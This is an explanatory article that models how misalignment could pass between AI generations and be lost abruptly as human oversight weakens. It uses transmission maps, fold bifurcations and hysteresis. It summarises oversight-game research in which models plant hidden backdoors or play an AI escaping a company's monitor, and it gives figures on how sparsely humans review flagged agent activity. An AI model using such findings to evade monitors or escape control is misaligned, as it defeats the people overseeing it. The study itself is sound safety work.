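# Thresholds in AI value transmission: whether alignment can be lost abruptly as human oversight weakens

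## What does it mean for values to be stable across generations of AI?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people who build them intend. The usual question is whether one particular system does so, but when AI systems help build other AI systems, a fault in one can also pass to the next, and from there to every later system. Whether such a chain stays close to the original intention depends on what each system inherits, how much people correct, and how far the systems' abilities exceed those of the people who judge them. As people do less, the chain might drift from that intention gradually, or it might stay close for a long time and then depart abruptly once human oversight falls below some threshold. The theory of dynamical systems, which studies what happens when the same rule is applied repeatedly to its own output, provides the mathematics for telling these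 cases apart.

Suppose a team trains model 2 with the help of model 1, which writes some of the training examples and grades some of the answers. Model 2 then does the same work, and more of it, for model 3. If model 1 gives slightly better grades to answers that flatter the user, model 2 will learn to flatter a little and to favor flattery when it grades. The team notices some of this and trains it out, but whatever they miss is passed on to model 3.

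Developers already work partly in this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people once drove every step of AI development, but that the company now delegates a growing share of it to AI systems, though no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided. If one eventually can, Anthropic's Jack Clark writes in a passage in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". The handover could be gradual. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post on how developers might entrust safety work to AI systems, expects human involvement to shrink continuously until the person who still presses the "approve" button is a rubber stamp.

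Faults can pass down such a chain in several ways. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats training data, architecture and fine-tuning objectives as the genetic material that models share. Some inherited traits are hard to see in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model was told to be obsessed with cats but only continued sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a fondness for cats too. Researchers dispute how general this effect is. The paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

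### From a chain of models to a map

A *generation* is one round in which existing AI systems and people train the next AI system. The letter n counts the rounds.

The *error* of a generation, x, is a single number for how far its values or behaviour are from what its developers intended. If the error is a share, it runs from 0 to 1. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the research group EleutherAI, uses one such share, the proportion of AI work that is uncooperative, meaning that sufficiently mature later audits would flag it as misbehaviour. The measure counts tasks rather than models because a model that misbehaves 5% of the time is neither simply cooperative nor simply uncooperative.

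The *transmission map*, f, is the rule that gives the next generation's error from this generation's error and the conditions of training:

x(n+1) = f(x(n))

A *fixed point* is a level of error x\* that the map leaves unchanged, so that x\* = f(x\*). If x\* is near zero, it is an *aligned fixed point*. A chain that reaches a fixed point stays there unless something disturbs it.

Something will always disturb a system at its fixed point, so the *multiplier* matters more than the fixed point itself. The multiplier is the factor by which a small displacement from the fixed point grows or shrinks in one generation, and it equals f′(x\*), the slope of the map at that point. With a multiplier of 0.9, an accident that raises the error 0.10 above the fixed point leaves it 0.09 above after one generation and 0.081 above after two. With a multiplier of 1.1, the same displacement grows to 0.11 and then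 0.121. The fixed point is *stable* when the multiplier's absolute value is below 1.

The *basin of attraction* of a fixed point is the set of starting errors from which the process settles there. Much of the optimism about handing alignment work to AI systems rests on the claim that alignment has a broad basin. Paul Christiano, quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, argued that a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction, would want its successors to match its overseer's preferences better than it does itself, so developers need only get "close enough". Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar hope, a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AI systems to take over the work need not be perfectly aligned or wise if the starting point is good enough.

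The post on passing the buck imagines an AI that simulates a skilled researcher for three months of work, then builds a simulator good for six months, which builds one for twelve, and so on. People in the discussion under the post disagree about whether the small slippages between steps would compound. The author replies that they might if nobody were watching for them, but that a varied population of simulators could notice and repair one another's faults. The author compares this to a ball in a bowl, but does not know whether the simulators could manage it. In terms of the map, the disagreement is about whether the multiplier is above or below 1.

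A *parameter* is a quantity other than the error x that affects the map. One example is *human input*, u, the share of existing error that people remove in one generation without relying on AI help. The map is then written f(x; u). As u changes, the fixed points normally shift a little, but at certain critical values their number or stability changes. This change is called a *bifurcation*. In the strict sense, a threshold in value transmission is a bifurcation at which the aligned fixed point disappears or stops attracting.

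### Why the resting point is not zero error

The aligned fixed point lies some distance from the intended values, because training adds error even when the previous generation was sound. EleutherAI calls this leakage, meaning uncooperative AI behaviour that well-behaved developers, human or AI, produce by accident. If a generation with no error produces a successor with error b, then f(0) = b, and zero is a fixed point only if b is zero. The error settles at the level where correction removes it as fast as inheritance and training add it.

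Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove a close analogue. They study generative models that undergo repeated retraining on a mixture of real data and the models' own output, with λ units of generated data for every unit of real data. A model has many parameters, so the norm of a matrix of slopes takes the place of the single multiplier. With unlimited data, the best attainable model is itself a fixed point. It is stable if λ is small enough, which means below one half when the model family can match the data almost perfectly. Finite data change the result. Each round then adds an error of its own, say e, and later rounds shrink it by a factor ρ below 1 without removing it. The total comes to

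e(1 + ρ + ρ² + …),

which approaches e/(1 − ρ). The models stay near the best one and do not settle on it.

In the experiments, models that trained only on their own output diverged every time. On photographs of faces, retraining stayed stable while λ was below 0.5. On a second set of images, one type of model remained stable even at λ = 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but, at least there, stricter than necessary. None of this is evidence about values. An AI system's work may become harder to judge as the models improve, which is not true of real photographs. Only the form of the result carries over, which is that stability depends on a steady supply of something from outside the loop and that some error remains.

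### A worked example

The simplest transmission map has three ingredients. Inherited error grows by a share r from one generation to the next if nobody intervenes. People remove the share u of it. Training adds new error b. Then

x(next) = (1 + r)(1 − u)x + b

The growth term r is the map's pessimistic assumption. Misalignment may grow between generations because a biased grader picks out the most biased answers, or because a fault that was rare in one system becomes common in the next. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* quotes Anthropic on a similar worry, that the rare misalignment of today's models keeps "growing more frequent but less understood". The map leaves out any correction by AI systems.

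The multiplier is m = (1 + r)(1 − u), the same at every level of error because the map is a straight line. Setting x(next) equal to x gives the resting error:

x\* = b/(1 − m)

Let r = 0.25 and b = 0.02. These values are only illustrative. EleutherAI's larger model has rough counterparts to r, b and u, but EleutherAI acknowledges that its estimates of several of them rest on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments. With u = 0.30, the multiplier is 1.25 × 0.70 = 0.875 and the resting error is 0.02/0.125 = 0.16. A chain that starts with no error has an error of 0.02 after one generation, 0.0375 after two and about 0.053 after three, and the error keeps rising ever more slowly towards 0.16. In a chain that starts at 0.40, the error falls to 0.37, then to about 0.34, and keeps falling towards 0.16.

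| Human input u | Multiplier | Resting error | Generations to close half the distance to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.750 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.875 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.32 | 10.7 |
| 0.22 | 0.975 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| 0.20 | 1.000 | none | never |

At u = 0.20 the multiplier is exactly 1. Each generation passes on all the error it received and adds another 0.02, so there is nowhere to rest. The general condition follows from requiring (1 + r)(1 − u) to be below 1:

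u > r/(1 + r)

With r = 0.25 the threshold is 0.20, because removing a fifth of an amount that has grown by a quarter brings it back to where it was. With r = 0.5 the threshold is one third, and with r = 1, where error doubles in each generation, people must remove more than half. The threshold does not depend on b, the amount of new error. Cleaner training reduces b and lowers the resting error in proportion, but it cannot stabilize a chain in which inherited error grows faster than people correct it.

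Writing the threshold as u₀ puts the resting error in a more telling form:

x\* = b/((1 + r)(u − u₀))

The resting error is inversely proportional to the margin between human input and the threshold. Cutting u from 0.30 to 0.25 halves the margin and doubles the error, from 0.16 to 0.32. A smaller further cut, to 0.22, raises the error to 0.80. The resting point stops being usefully aligned long before the chain becomes unstable. EleutherAI sets its high-risk line at an uncooperative share of 10%, which it calls somewhat arbitrary. Keeping the resting error below that line requires u above 0.36 in this example, although the chain remains stable down to 0.20. If x is a share, it cannot exceed 1, so the formula also fails slightly above the threshold, once u falls below 0.216.

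Crossing the threshold in this straight-line map also causes no abrupt loss of alignment. Starting from zero error, the chain reaches an error of about 0.18 after ten generations with u = 0.22, 0.20 with u = 0.20 and 0.22 with u = 0.18. Only the first of these chains has a fixed point, yet an observer would struggle to tell the three apart. Abrupt loss requires a curved map, in which the aligned fixed point can disappear while its error is still moderate, and restoring it takes more human input than keeping it would have.

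A straight line also cannot model a limit on how large a starting error can be and still be corrected. When the multiplier is below 1, the basin of attraction contains every possible starting error, so even a badly misaligned first generation would recover. The claim that developers must get "close enough" assumes that some starting errors fall outside the basin, which requires a curve.

### What the map assumes

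The map is an idealisation, and conclusions from it hold only as far as its assumptions do.

- Values reduce to one number. This fails if different faults behave differently, as one commenter on the post about human values suggests in calling the basin "very thin along some dimensions" and very thick along others: a single growing fault can then hide inside a falling average.
- The target stands still and is the right one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models human values that drift and finds that a rigid alignment to them can obstruct timely change, while the post about human values points out that the overseers' own preferences may be distorted from the start.
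- People remove the same share of every error, large or small, open or hidden. A critic of the proposal to pass the buck objects that developers who train against signs of scheming mostly cannot tell whether they have removed the scheming or only the signs, and in that case the true u is lower than the apparent one.
- One lineage stands for all AI systems. Competition between systems would break this, because alignment that people have installed may still lose ground if it brings no advantage, as *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) argues.
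- The same map applies in each generation. A new training method or a jump in capability would replace it with another, and the loop may also wear down its own parameters: *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating routine work destroys the training ground on which people learn to check AI output.
- Parameters change slowly compared with the time the chain needs to settle. A rapid fall in human input would break this, since the chain would then lag behind a resting point that keeps moving.

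The last assumption is least likely to hold near the threshold, because the error takes longest to settle there. EleutherAI assumes a major model release about every six months. If each release counts as a generation, a chain with u = 0.22 needs almost fourteen years to cover half the distance to its resting error. The figure of 0.80 describes where the chain is heading only if human input stays nearly constant all that time. If u kept falling, the error at any moment would be well below the resting value for that moment, and a low measured error would be weak evidence that a stable resting point still existed.

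## What do human input and the capability gap measure, and how fast are they changing?

The transmission map represents human oversight as one number, the human input u. This number can fall because people supply less of the training data and feedback, do less of the work of building the model, judge less accurately, or step in less often. These changes tend to happen together, but they act on different terms of the map.

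Suppose the next AI generation learns its values partly from material that people produced and partly from material that the current generation produced. Only the AI material carries the current generation's error, so the human material dilutes it. If people supply 30% of the material and all of it has equal influence, the inherited error falls by 30% even if nobody notices any of it, and u = 0.30. Mistakes in the human material count towards the new error, b.

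When an AI system takes over grading from people, correction may continue, but it then depends on that system's own values. The map therefore needs a separate term, *AI-assisted correction* (k), for the strength of correction that works only to the extent that the AI systems doing it are still aligned. Handing the grading to a well-aligned AI lowers u and raises k. The next model may be no worse, and the developer may see no difference until the AI graders become misaligned.

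The human share of development labour is less closely connected to the map. An engineer who writes code to load data contributes nothing to u, so u does not change if an AI system takes over that job, although the system's mistakes may add to b. If an AI system takes over testing models for misbehaviour, or deciding what to retrain, u falls and k may rise. Whether a falling human share of labour can itself produce a threshold is a separate question.

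Reviewers who judge less accurately recognise fewer faults. They therefore remove fewer, which lowers u, and approve more bad answers while the model is learning, which raises b.

The frequency of correction affects u alone. If people carry out j rounds of correction in a generation, and each round removes a share v of the error that remains, then

u = 1 − (1 − v)^j

Two rounds of review that each remove a fifth of the error give u = 0.36, which makes the resting error 0.10 in the earlier worked example. With one round, u is 0.20, which is exactly the threshold. The reviewers are as good as before, but they do less reviewing per generation. The same thing happens if people keep to their old schedule while the generations become shorter.

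### Why a wider gap acts on two terms at once

The *capability gap* is how much more capable the system being trained is than those who judge it. It changes the terms of the map, though it is not one of them. A person who cannot follow a long proof or a large program has to judge it by its surface. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. If graders do this during training, the model learns to produce these surface features, and b rises. The team relies on the same judgement when it later looks for faults that the model inherited, so u falls.

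A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the two effects combine. Let d be the share of faults that human reviewers recognise. Suppose unchecked training would add an error of 0.05 in each generation, and reviewers keep out the share d of it, so b = 0.05(1 − d). Suppose also that reviewers have time to examine half of the inherited faults, so u = 0.5d. Inherited error again grows by a quarter per generation.

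| Faults recognised (d) | Human input u | New error b | Resting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.030 | none |

When recognition drops from 60% to 50%, the lower u alone would double the resting error from 0.16 to 0.32, and the higher b alone would raise it to 0.20. The two effects multiply, so together they raise it to 0.40.

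The calculation assumes that the same recognition rate applies to grading and auditing. A developer can weaken that link by auditing with different people or methods from those used in training. The gap also matters much less where answers can be checked without relying on a person's opinion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that models trained on their own output improve where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and deteriorate where they are not. It ranks formal proof checkers as the strongest of the available signals and a model's own opinion of its work as the weakest. No proof checker exists for values, so the calculation is more likely to hold for them than for mathematics.

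### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Researchers can measure how oversight depends on the gap if AI models play both sides. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, staged contests between a "Houdini", which tries to defeat oversight, and a "Guard", usually a weaker model, which tries to stop it. They recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Each model received one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini, because a model may be better at deceiving than at detecting. A Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H with probability

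p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the scores are equal, 36% of the time when it is 100 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

The contests took four forms:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out, by discussion and vote, which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge without access to the source text decides between two models that argue for opposite answers.
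- In Backdoor Code, Houdini plants a hidden fault in a program that must still pass its ordinary tests, and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, ability helped Houdini more than the Guard because more capable models were more likely to write a working backdoor, though they were no better at hiding one.

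Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. They estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In all four games, oversight generally succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

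These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. The chain works only if every link does, so the probabilities multiply, and three links that each succeed 80% of the time give 51% overall. Engels and colleagues used the number of links that gave the best result in each game. They calculated these results without playing out the chains, and they assumed that each link succeeds or fails independently. In a real chain, an early mistake could make later ones more or less likely.

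Neither 9.4% nor 51.7% can safely be used as a value of u in the map. The Guards were AI models, so the results are more directly relevant to k, and they apply to u only if a weak model is a fair substitute for a person. The Houdinis deceived because they were prompted to, whereas many faults that pass between generations involve no deception. Winning a contest is also different from removing a share of existing error. The results are still useful for showing that oversight gets harder at a different rate in each task, so one curve is unlikely to relate the capability gap to human input for every kind of fault.

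In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced the problem of weak-to-strong generalization, which is whether a strong model can overcome the mistakes of a weak supervisor. The score starts from the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers, and measures the share of that difference that weak supervision recovers. Anthropic reports that in a 2026 project two researchers recovered about 23% and a team of Claude agents recovered 97%, but that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If strong models could also overcome a weak supervisor's mistakes about values, b would be smaller than the supervisor's error rate suggests. However, the test requires correct answers, which are missing for systems whose work exceeds their judges' understanding.

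In a recent test on ordinary work, Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat service. People had missed all of those bugs, so AI review can catch bugs that human reviewers miss. The sample leaves out every bug that people caught, so it cannot show what the company would lose if Claude reviewed alone. People also wrote the code, and Claude may catch a smaller share of the bugs in code written by Claude if author and reviewer have the same blind spots.

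### How far people have left the loop

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on the human share of its own work. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines in production that the company can attribute to Claude. Including scripts and experimental code, the company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more.

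Neither number measures who was in control, because a person who writes none of the code can still reject most of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 coding sessions and finds that in a typical session people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

People may not be reading the code closely enough. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says that human review has become a bottleneck. Even an engineer who went from spending a fifth of the day on review to spending all of it would have only five times as many hours to review eight times as much code. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to read those lines.

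Anthropic also reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, as judged by another Claude model. The company takes this as evidence that the code works. But a falling correction rate is ambiguous on its own, because a good model with attentive reviewers can produce the same number of corrections as a worse model with inattentive ones. If people remove a share u of an error x, they correct u times x, which is 0.048 both when u is 0.30 and x is 0.16 and when u is 0.15 and x is 0.32.

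Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to take the second possibility seriously. They argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. People who must approve one action after another stop looking closely. If a developer treats their approvals as signs of success and trains on them, the model learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. In the map, u falls and b rises, which can happen even if the capability gap stays the same.

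This position paper does not estimate the size of the effect. Much of its evidence concerns people who use AI for writing or coding, and may not apply to specialists whose job is to find faults in models. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper's response is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorize steps in a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it does not show that they will fail to adapt.

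In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader index of automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

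According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The index therefore relies on an AI system to measure how much work people still do, and any errors in its ratings would carry over into the index. The index also records that someone supervises a task at AL4, but not how well or whether that person supervises one task or fifty.

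Anthropic's figures on monitoring come closer to measuring human input. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. Another automated system examined finished work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic flags between 0.1% and 0.2% of all agent activity for further review. If these are the same flags, a person sees about one transcript in one to two million.

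Even those 50 cases hardly count under the strict definition of u, because AI systems selected them. If the monitors missed some kind of misbehaviour, the human reviewers would miss it too. This human review belongs largely to k, although a person makes the final decision. The figures leave out the other testing that Anthropic's staff do on their models. They also describe how agents behave at work, which is only indirect evidence about the values that training passes on.

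The company's third measure is the share of computing power that goes to safety work. In one week of July, that share was about 6% for all of Anthropic's AI research and about 12% for the research that AI carried out itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so both shares are conservative. Neither share measures oversight, since a careful person using little computing power may remove more error than a large automated experiment.

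Much less is public about training data, even though its human share would be the easiest of these quantities to relate to u. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's list of data sources for its Claude 4 models, which includes public web pages, paid contractors, users who opted in and data Anthropic generated itself, but gives no proportions. As for feedback, Chen and colleagues find that in nearly all the research they survey, an automatic signal determines what counts as an improvement, while people audit the outcome and decide whether to deploy it. Their survey covers published research, and they note that leading companies' practices are visible only where the companies choose to publish them.

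Outside checks on the speed of change are recent and incomplete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

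METR's judgement still deserves more weight than the earlier staff estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company itself expects that the true figure was lower. METR (2026) had objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey. The two organisations also differ on how far automation had gone by the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

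A doubling of speed could affect the map in two ways. If new generations arrive twice as often while people correct on the old schedule, the number of correction rounds per generation halves, which was enough to reach the threshold in the example with two rounds. If generations arrive as often as before but each is a larger advance, the capability gap at each step widens and people can recognise fewer faults. A developer could offset either effect by correcting faster, but if it uses AI to do so, the extra correction counts as part of k.

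### The missing conversion

No published function converts any of these figures into u, k or b. A function for u would have to combine the share of faults that people examine, the share of those that they recognise, and the share of those that retraining removes. Monitoring statistics provide some evidence about the first share and oversight games about the second, but for different systems and different faults. Neither measures whether a correction lasts into the next generation.

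There is even less data for k. It is defined in terms of how correction weakens as the AI overseers become less aligned, but in Engels and colleagues' contests every Guard had instructions to help. To estimate k, researchers would need to run similar contests with Guards that are misaligned to a known degree. To estimate b, they would need a predecessor known to be sound and a measurement of the error in the model it helps to train.

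Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether its overseer notices. A low count of corrections could mean that the model is good or that the reviewer is inattentive, and knowing how many errors were planted makes it possible to tell which. A developer could similarly estimate u by planting faults in training material and looking for them in the next model. The estimate would apply to that kind of fault at one size of gap.

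Without such tests, the headline figures cannot show where any real company falls on the map. If Claude leads 26% of the work, u is not necessarily 0.74, because people might direct the other 74% and remove hardly any error, or they might remove most of it through a few well-chosen checks.

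## How can a small loss of human input make a stable aligned state vanish?

The straight-line map left out AI-assisted correction, which weakens as the systems that do it become misaligned. EleutherAI describes the danger as a race in which people rely on AI help to keep oversight up to date and, if they fall behind, lose the help they needed to catch up. Adding this dependence to the map turns the line into a curve, and a modest cut in human input can then remove the aligned fixed point.

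### A map with AI-assisted correction

The simplest map with this property is

x(next) = x + b − ux − kx(1 − x)

Here x is the share of AI work that is misaligned, so any result above 1 counts as 1. Training adds the new error b, and people remove ux. The last term is the error that AI systems remove. It contains x because there must be error to correct, and 1 − x because aligned systems must do the correcting. It is therefore zero when all or none of the work is aligned, and reaches its maximum of k/4 at x = 0.5.

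The map omits the growth term r from the earlier worked example, so inherited error passes on unchanged unless someone removes some of it. Any threshold must therefore have a cause other than error growth.

Let b = 0.05 and k = 0.15. These values are illustrative, and many other formulas would also make AI correction depend on aligned AI. With u = 0.05, a chain that starts with no error has an error of 0.05 after one generation, 0.09 after two and 0.12 after three, and it settles at 0.33. At that level, people remove 0.017 per generation and AI systems remove 0.033, which together equal the 0.05 of new error.

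### Following human input downward

Setting x(next) equal to x gives a quadratic equation, so the map can have two fixed points. The lower one is the resting error:

x\* = (u + k − √((u + k)² − 4bk)) / 2k

The multiplier at the lower fixed point is 1 − √((u + k)² − 4bk). The formulas for the upper fixed point and its multiplier have a plus sign in front of the square root, so the multiplier is above 1 and the point is unstable. A chain that starts just below the upper point falls back to the resting error, and a chain that starts just above it climbs to 1. The upper point is therefore the edge of the resting error's basin of attraction.

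| Human input u | Resting error | Multiplier at the resting error | Edge of the basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.82 | none (every start recovers) |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 0.0232 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 0.02 | none | – | – |

Halving human input from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the resting error by 0.10. The next cut, of 0.02, raises it by another 0.10, and the final cut, of less than 0.002, raises it by 0.08. Meanwhile, the error at the edge of the basin falls, until the two points coincide at an error of 0.58 when u = 0.0232. Below that level of input, the only fixed point is an error of 1, where all AI work is misaligned.

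The reason is easiest to see in the total amount of error that people and AI systems can remove in one generation:

ux + kx(1 − x) = (u + k)x − kx²

This total rises with x at first, because there is more to correct. It later falls, because fewer aligned systems remain to do the correcting. Its maximum is at x = (u + k)/2k, where it equals (u + k)²/4k. If the maximum is larger than b, there is a level of error at which removal exactly balances the new error. If it is smaller, correction cannot keep up at any level. The aligned fixed point therefore exists as long as (u + k)²/4k is at least b, and solving for u gives the threshold:

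u = 2√(bk) − k

With b = 0.05 and k = 0.15, this threshold is 0.1732 − 0.15, or about 0.023. At u = 0.03, correction can remove at most 0.054 per generation, slightly more than the 0.05 that training adds. At u = 0.02, it can remove at most 0.048, which is slightly less than training adds.

A *fold bifurcation*, or saddle-node bifurcation, occurs when a stable and an unstable fixed point meet and both disappear. Team Ocean's *Saddle-Node Bifurcation*, course slides that cite Steven Strogatz's textbook on nonlinear dynamics, calls it "the basic mechanism by which fixed points are created and destroyed". The slides' standard example is dx/dt = r + x². When r is negative, the right-hand side is zero at two values of x, one a stable fixed point and the other unstable. The two points merge at r = 0 and disappear when r is positive.

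The transmission map takes the same form once its change per generation is written as

x(next) − x = ε + k(x − c)²

where c = (u + k)/2k and ε = b − (u + k)²/4k. The quantity ε is the shortfall in correction at the level of error where correction is strongest. It plays the part of r, and the fold occurs when it passes zero.

MathWorld's *Fold Bifurcation* lists the formal conditions. At the critical point, the change per generation and its slope must both be zero, the curve must bend upward, and moving the parameter must raise the curve. The curvature here is 2k, or 0.30, and each unit of human input that people withdraw raises the change by x, which is 0.58 at the fold, so all the conditions hold. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Saddle-node bifurcation*, equilibria collide and disappear in this way in all but specially arranged cases. A somewhat different curve with the same general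 shape would also have a fold, but at different values of u and x.

### Why restoring the old level is not enough

Suppose human input u falls to 0.02 and stays there until the error reaches 1. Raising u back to 0.03, where the error was once stable at 0.44, then does not reduce it. No aligned systems remain to help with correction, so people must do it alone. They remove u in each generation while training adds b, so the error falls only if u exceeds b, which is 0.05, more than twice the human input at which the aligned state vanished.

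This difference between the level of human input at which a state is lost and the level that restores it is called *hysteresis*. For any u between 0.023 and 0.05, the chain can settle at either a moderate error or an error of 1, depending on its history. Two developers with the same level of human input and training methods could end up in different states because one had once let its human input fall too far.

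The extra effort need not be permanent. At u = 0.06 the error takes 15 generations to fall from 1 to below 0.76, and at u = 0.10 it takes five. By then enough aligned systems exist for human input of 0.03 to complete the recovery. But people must make this effort without trustworthy AI help, and perhaps after years of relying on it. If oversight skills fade with disuse, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, people may be unable to provide the required input when it is needed.

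*The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models human dependence on AI, also contains hysteresis. In one range of its parameter K, people who start out autonomous keep nearly all their capability, while people who start out dependent end up with none. The dependent state persists at every value of K, so changing K alone never restores capability. However, the autonomous state disappears through a bifurcation other than a fold.

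Hysteresis matters less if a developer can go back to an earlier model. A company that kept a copy of a model with an error of 0.33 could train from that copy and put the chain back inside the basin. EleutherAI suggests a related policy of using older, better-proven systems for AI development instead of the newest ones. But an older system may be less able to judge a more capable successor's work, which would lower k or raise b. The restarted chain would also drift away again if human input stayed at 0.02.

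### Why the loss can take a long time

The aligned fixed point disappears when human input u falls below a precise threshold, but the error does not jump at that point. Just below the threshold, correction still removes almost as much error as training adds. If u falls from 0.03 to 0.02, the error starts at 0.44 and takes about 130 generations to reach 1. The rise from 0.50 to 0.60 takes about 50 of those generations, with the error growing by less than 0.002 per generation near 0.57. The rise from 0.70 to 1 takes fewer than 30. If u falls to zero instead, the error takes only about 30 generations to go from 0.44 to 1.

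The delay occurs because the chain has to pass through a region around x = c where, when ε is small and positive, the formula gives very little change per generation. If we treat the generations as continuous time and add up the time spent at each level, a complete passage takes about π/√(kε). Close to the threshold, ε is nearly proportional to the distance between u and its critical value, so the time grows as one over the square root of that distance. At a quarter of the distance, the passage takes about twice as long. At u = 0.023, which is 0.0002 below the threshold, the climb from 0.44 to 1 would take about 680 generations.

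This *inverse square-root law* applies to folds in general. *Bottlenecking phenomenon near saddle node remnant Duffing oscillator* (1998) reports that simulations and an electronic circuit confirmed it. Canela and Sardanyés (2021) note that extremely long delays are typical near bifurcations in the kinds of equations that model ecosystems, lasers and chemical reactions. They trace the delay near folds to dynamics among the complex numbers. In the transmission map, the fixed-point equation still has solutions below the threshold, but they have become complex. At u = 0.02 they are 0.57 ± 0.11i. As u rises toward the threshold, the imaginary part shrinks to zero and the passage becomes slower.

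A chain near this region looks much like one that has a stable resting point. Suppose human input starts at 0.05, with the error at its resting value of 0.33, and then falls by 0.001 in each generation. Human input crosses the threshold in the 27th generation, when the error is only 0.41. The error rises by 0.0045 in the generation before the crossing, by 0.0047 in the generation of the crossing and by 0.0048 in the generation after. Thirteen generations later, when human input has fallen to 0.01, the error is still only 0.49. Nothing in this record marks the point where the aligned state ceased to exist, and chance variation between real generations would hide the small changes in slope.

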